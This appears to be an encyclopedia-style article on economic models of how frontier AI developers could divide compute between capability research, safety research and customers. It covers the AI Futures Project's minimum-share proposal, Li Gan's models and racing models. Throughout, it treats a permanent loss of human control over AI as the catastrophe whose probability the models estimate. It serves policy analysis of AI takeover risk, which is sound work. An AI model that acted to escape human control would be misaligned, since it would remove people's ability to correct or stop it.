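A developer uses its compute for capability research, safety research and inference for customers, so a larger share for safety has to come from one of the other two. OpenAI's 2023 pledge did not specify which. Taking compute from capability research slows progress, while taking it from inference reduces service to customers and the company's revenue.

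### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) includes an option for the US government to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group, which forecasts AI development, would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of that share on capability research. The government would raise the minimum once the rules were working.

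To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid working with the company's newest methods, since they would have to publish them.

Outside auditors would check the customer share. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise they could disguise research as customer service.

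The AI Futures Project prefers direct limits on risk, if assessors can estimate risk well enough. It objects to fixed shares because they gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, and time is worth more later. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a conditional version, in which resources would move from automated AI research to customers or safety only after that research crossed a danger threshold.

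### Gan's model

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan built on this proposal to compare the two sources of compute. The model covers a future period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. In the AI Futures Project's example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

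The company divides its compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Gan starts with 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability then advances at this speed:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)<sup>ε</sup>

- F is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.
- K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, so xK is the amount used for capability research.
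- ε (epsilon) sets how strongly progress responds to that compute. Gan uses ½, so four times the compute doubles the speed.
- φ(F) (phi) is the productivity of research when a model of capability F helps with it. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold over the period.

Suppose the company moves 10 percentage points of its compute to safety research. If that compute comes from capability research, x falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and progress slows to (0.40 ÷ 0.50)<sup>½</sup> = 0.894 of its previous speed, a drop of about 11%. If it comes from serving customers, x stays at 0.50 and progress doesn't slow.

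| | 10 points from capability research | 10 points from customers |
|---|---|---|
| New split (research, safety, customers) | 40%, 15%, 45% | 50%, 15%, 35% |
| Speed of progress | 11% slower | Unchanged |
| End of the period | Month 19.3 | Month 18 |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 37% faster | 37% faster |
| Cost to customers | Better models arrive later | Services worth 12% less during the 18 months |

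The delay is only 1.3 months because the company's compute keeps growing. Tripling safety's share of compute makes knowledge grow just 37% faster, because Gan assumes that half of this knowledge needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share. The value of services also grows with the square root of compute, so customers who lose 22% of their compute lose 12% of the value (1 − √(35 ÷ 45)).

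The same formula gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. With 5% of compute for capability research, progress would run at about a third of its original speed and the period would last 33 months. The group expects some of the published safety work to advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which would shorten the period to 28 months. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so the period could last up to 30 months. The proposal therefore fits within that limit only if safety work speeds up capability research enough.

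### Risk per month and risk per step

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with each month that a model is in use, because it has more chances to do harm. The rest comes from each step to a more capable model, whose behaviour nobody knows yet. This second part depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Gan combines them as follows:

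risk rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here h(F) is the risk per month of using a model of capability F, k(F) is the risk per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk.

Suppose a step takes two months and carries a risk of 1% for each month plus 3% for the step itself, or about 5% in total. If the company takes four months instead and learns nothing about safety, the total rises to about 7%. If it learns enough to halve both risks before it starts the step, the total over four months falls to about 3.5%.

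Slowing down can therefore make catastrophe more likely if safety research is ineffective. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that minimum shares that delay the end of the period by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

### The effect of early safety research

Gan lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, equal to about two months of average service. If customers take this loss as a constant cut, the safety share is 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 58%.

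Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51% at the same cost. Safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Capability research keeps its 50% throughout, so no model is delayed. What the company learns early reduces every later risk, and customers lose less from an early cut because the company has less compute then and its models are weaker.

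| Assumed risk at full speed | Constant safety share | Most safety research early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

In every row, the early plan cuts the risk accumulated over the period by about 49%. The chance of catastrophe falls by a smaller proportion when the starting risk is high, because a company that avoids one disaster may still have another later.

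This supports Leike's view that preparation should come before scale-up, but it assumes that what researchers learn early still applies to later models. Gan relaxes that assumption in the companion paper, for a 12-month pause in which compute moves from capability research to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, the best time for the pause moves from the beginning to month 9. But waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, so pausing early would be a fairly small mistake.

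### When capability research is the cheaper source

Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model arrives. Under the constant plan, a point of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a point taken from customers. Whether taking it from research is the better choice depends on how much customers lose by getting new models later.

At the end of the period, the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If it can give all of that compute to customers, their share rises to 95%, and any delay postpones that increase. In that case, customers lose 68% more when the company takes a percentage point of compute from research than when it takes the point from them directly. Taking it from research reduces risk by only 25% more, which doesn't justify the larger loss to customers.

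If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, there is no jump to postpone, so customers lose only the better quality of later models during a delay. They lose 6% less when a point is taken from research than from a direct cut. Capability research is then the better source, since taking compute from it also removes more risk. The better source changes when customers could use about 63.5% of the company's compute at the end of the period.

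Larger cuts also favour taking compute from research, because each further percentage point is worth more to customers as they keep less. Once customers are giving up more than about 30% of the value of their services, taking any further compute from research loses less value than taking it from them, even if all the freed chips could serve customers.

The company's starting split matters too. One percentage point of compute is a smaller fraction of a large research programme, so giving it up causes less delay. If research already uses more than 64% of compute, the company loses less by taking the compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use later.

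Anthropic may be in that position. Gan calculates from the company's October 2026 registration statement that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. Anthropic also reported that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity, so cutting the customer share would leave less for customers who already wanted more. On this evidence, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

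However, "everything else" includes free users, staff use and safety work. If the total is 73% and those uses take more than 9 percentage points, capability research is below the 64% line. The corresponding minimum for 2025 was 62%, and Epoch AI put research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute spending that year. The accounts are decent evidence about Anthropic in 2026, but they aren't conclusive about other developers.

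### What Gan assumes

The starting risk of 75% comes from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its proposal. Gan also cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk reduces the benefit but doesn't change which source is cheaper.

A more serious uncertainty is how much risk a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict limits on risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would produce that reduction, which implies that each month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later risk.

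If safety research is half as productive, a nearly identical constant plan lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 94% to 88%. If it is a quarter as productive, the plan lowers the chance from 98% to 97%. The starting figures are higher because the company's existing safety work also achieves less.

Gan's main results also assume that the danger ends with the period, perhaps because the final models help to align their successors. If the final model remains as dangerous, and only further safety research reduces that danger, the chance of catastrophe under the constant plan is 99%. The large reductions therefore depend on safety research being productive and the dangerous period being short.

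Some assumptions can also reverse the answer about who should pay, however much freed compute customers could use:

| Assumption | Gan's value | Capability research is cheaper | Customers are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share for capability research | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Response of progress to compute (ε) | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Power of compute that gives the value of services | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |

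The last row concerns how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. At a power of 0.25, the first chips provide most of the value, so a small cut from a large share removes little value but a deep cut removes a lot. Changing the length of the period matters much less. Gan tried lengths from 9 to 36 months, and none reversed the answer.

The choice between safety and capability is less clear-cut when safety work also advances capability. Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Moving 10 points of compute from customers to safety then speeds up progress by about 2%, although capability research gets no more compute. Moving the 10 points from capability research slows progress by 8%, compared with 11% when safety work doesn't advance capability.

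The constant plan still works almost as well, leaving a risk of 59% instead of 58%. But customers get better models sooner, so they lose less under the plan than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this in advance could have required more safety research for the same loss to customers and lowered the risk by about 5 more percentage points. Companies would therefore need to measure these side effects as well as report how much compute each project used.

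### A model in which companies choose

Gan's model has one developer, which follows the regulator's rule. Rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on any delay. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model what competing companies would choose for themselves. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety as it races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. The model has no customers, so a company can put more resources into safety only by putting fewer into speed.

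With more companies in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also reduce the risk, because some of the resources go to safety.

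This helps explain why a developer might not slow its research even where Gan's model favours slowing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) extends the compute model to competing developers and separates the pressure to race into impatience, the risk each company imposes on others, and the contest to finish first.

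In all these models, a developer can improve safety by devoting its own resources to it. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the companies do. If that were true, taking compute from customers would not reduce the risk, and companies could reduce it only by developing more slowly.
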